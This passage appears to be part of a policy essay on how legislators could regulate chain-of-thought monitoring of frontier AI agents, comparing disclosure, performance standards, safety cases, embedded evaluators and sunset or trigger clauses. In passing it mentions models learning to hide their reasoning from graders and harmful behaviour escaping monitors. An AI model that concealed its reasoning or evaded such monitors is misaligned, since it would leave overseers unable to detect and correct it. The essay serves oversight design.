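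Legislators could justify this rule as a temporary limit on the most capable models, starting when a common test exists. Until then, they could require developers to notify a regulator of any design they expect to make models harder to monitor. Legislators could no longer justify the rule if opaque models turned out to be several times as efficient and developers abroad were free to build them, because it would then mostly hold back the firms that obeyed it.

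### Choosing the form of the rule

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when its results appear. Technique mandates control how the firm acts, and work best if firms are similar enough for one method to suit them all. Performance standards control the results, and work best if officials can measure them. If firms differ and officials can't easily measure the results, Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating the planning. American meat processors, for example, have to work out where contamination could enter their own production lines and then control those points. Inspectors can check that they have done so without testing every piece of meat.

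Officials can't yet measure how safe a frontier developer's agents are, which counts against a performance standard. There are also few frontier developers, and their models all reason at least partly in text. So the scheme gives some support to requiring a chain-of-thought monitor. That support would weaken if developers' designs diverged.

| Form of rule | What the regulator needs | How it tends to fail |
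|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Enough access to check the reports | A firm reports bad news and carries on |
| Comply-or-explain | A published baseline and critical readers | Firms give stock excuses |
| Performance standard | A measure that outsiders can verify | Firms improve the number and not the safety |
| Management-based rule | Inspectors who can recognise a bad plan | Planning becomes paperwork |
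| Safety case | Experts with the power to reject it | Writers look only for evidence of safety |
| Outside or embedded evaluators | Rules on access, pay and independence | Evaluators depend on the firm they judge |
| Technique mandate with an expiry date | Data for a review before that date | Politics decides whether it continues |

Under comply-or-explain, a firm follows a code of practice or publishes its reasons for departing from it. British listed companies have followed this rule for corporate governance since the 1990s. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 of them and found that compliance rose between 1998 and 2004, but that companies which departed from the code often gave standard explanations. In October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's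 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices, which include watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents resume work, could serve as a baseline for AI. Comply-or-explain would suit unusual firms, such as a developer whose models write no reasoning, as long as somebody could reject a poor explanation.

Performance standards need a number that means the same thing at every company. OpenAI wants to set its capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. TechCrunch reported that Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders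 can't verify them.

Perplexity is hard to compare across models because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are 2^(600/200) = 8 and 2^(600/250), or about 5.3. A regulator could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but would also have to stop developers from training on the test passages.

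There is some evidence that management-based rules work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. These factories cut their toxic releases more than comparable ones elsewhere, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Massachusetts, for example, made factories write a plan but not carry it out. While planning, managers apparently found savings they had missed. A monitor saves an AI developer no money when nothing goes wrong, so planning might do less for AI safety.

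AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues for organisational governance standards and liability for what agents do, because companies need to change before they will reliably use existing control tools. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, goes further. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that people should look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. He may well be right about the cause. Inspectors can't order a company to care, but they can check who has the authority to stop a run and whether anyone has used it.

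### Safety cases and evaluators

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the most information. A safety case also lets a developer whose system lacks readable reasoning argue for a different safeguard.

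In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include sandboxes that the company keeps attacking to find gaps, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run. Under these guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide anything there. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. IT之家 adds that several senior managers would review each case, any of whom could veto the run,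 and that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

Mowshowitz wrote that full implementation would be far ahead of current practice, though perhaps not enough. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms, and an outside regulator must accept the case before a platform can operate. An AI regulator would need the same power, as well as staff who can understand the safety case.

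A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A developer whose agents have caused no disaster so far could easily make the same mistake. Feakins and colleagues see significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have written, and want them to learn more from older safety-critical industries.

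Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing scrutiny. Davies and Bearman note that in a pilot assessment by METR, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk, but it worries about leaks. An evaluator embedded in the company can see more than a visitor and is harder to mislead, but may come to think like the staff or depend on the company for access. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and rotate them to guard against this. An AI regulator could do the same and pay the evaluators from a levy, so that no developer pays its own evaluators.

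### What to report, or which test to run

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report specific information, such as the share of harmful behavior that escapes their monitors, without prescribing the test used to produce it. Their main reason is that methods improve quickly, so a rule requiring today's test would keep developers using it after someone had built a better one. Developers could also train towards a fixed test. The idea came partly from the researchers they consulted, whose most substantive comment was to avoid prescribing evaluation methods. Developers could choose their own test, but they would have to say how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use.

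The case against open-ended duties is that nobody can tell when a firm has broken one. From 1995 Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a requirement to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but couldn't say what speed would have been legal. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the rule as too vague, and the legislature soon set a limit of 75. A regulator could have the same trouble with a developer that reports an escape rate of 3 percent on its own test. If the regulator objects that the test was too easy, the developer can answer that the law let it choose the test.

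The objection applies even to a pure disclosure rule, because one purpose of disclosure is comparison. Davies and Bearman suggest a shared set of threats for testing monitors, so part of the test could be the same for every developer. An outside body could run that part on every frontier model, with new cases each time, while developers chose their other tests freely. Davies and Bearman cite an outside study of faithfulness that covered 18 frontier models, so this is practical for at least some measures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could write the shared cases, but a regulator should choose which of them count, since otherwise the companies would be choosing the tests they are judged on.

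### Rules that start and end on conditions

An expiry date is meant to prevent what happened with scrubbers, which stayed compulsory until Congress changed the law. A CoT monitoring mandate might last three years and then lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Each time it came up for renewal, the burden would be on supporters to show what the monitors had caught. Developers would have to keep data from the start, including cases that the monitor missed but someone found by other means.

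The weakness of an expiry date is that a rule can lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired. A law could reduce this risk by letting a regulator extend the mandate once, for a year, after publishing evidence that the tool still worked.

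A law can also be written to start only when a condition is met. Ansari describes O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when automation has made compliance cheap enough. This would suit smaller developers, who could stay exempt from monitoring until its price fell below a stated share of what they spend on running agents. New Jersey's smart-gun law also had a trigger, which opponents blocked by keeping one pistol out of shops. A trigger for AI monitoring should therefore depend on something no single company can withhold, such as the lowest price at which several suppliers will monitor a million tokens.
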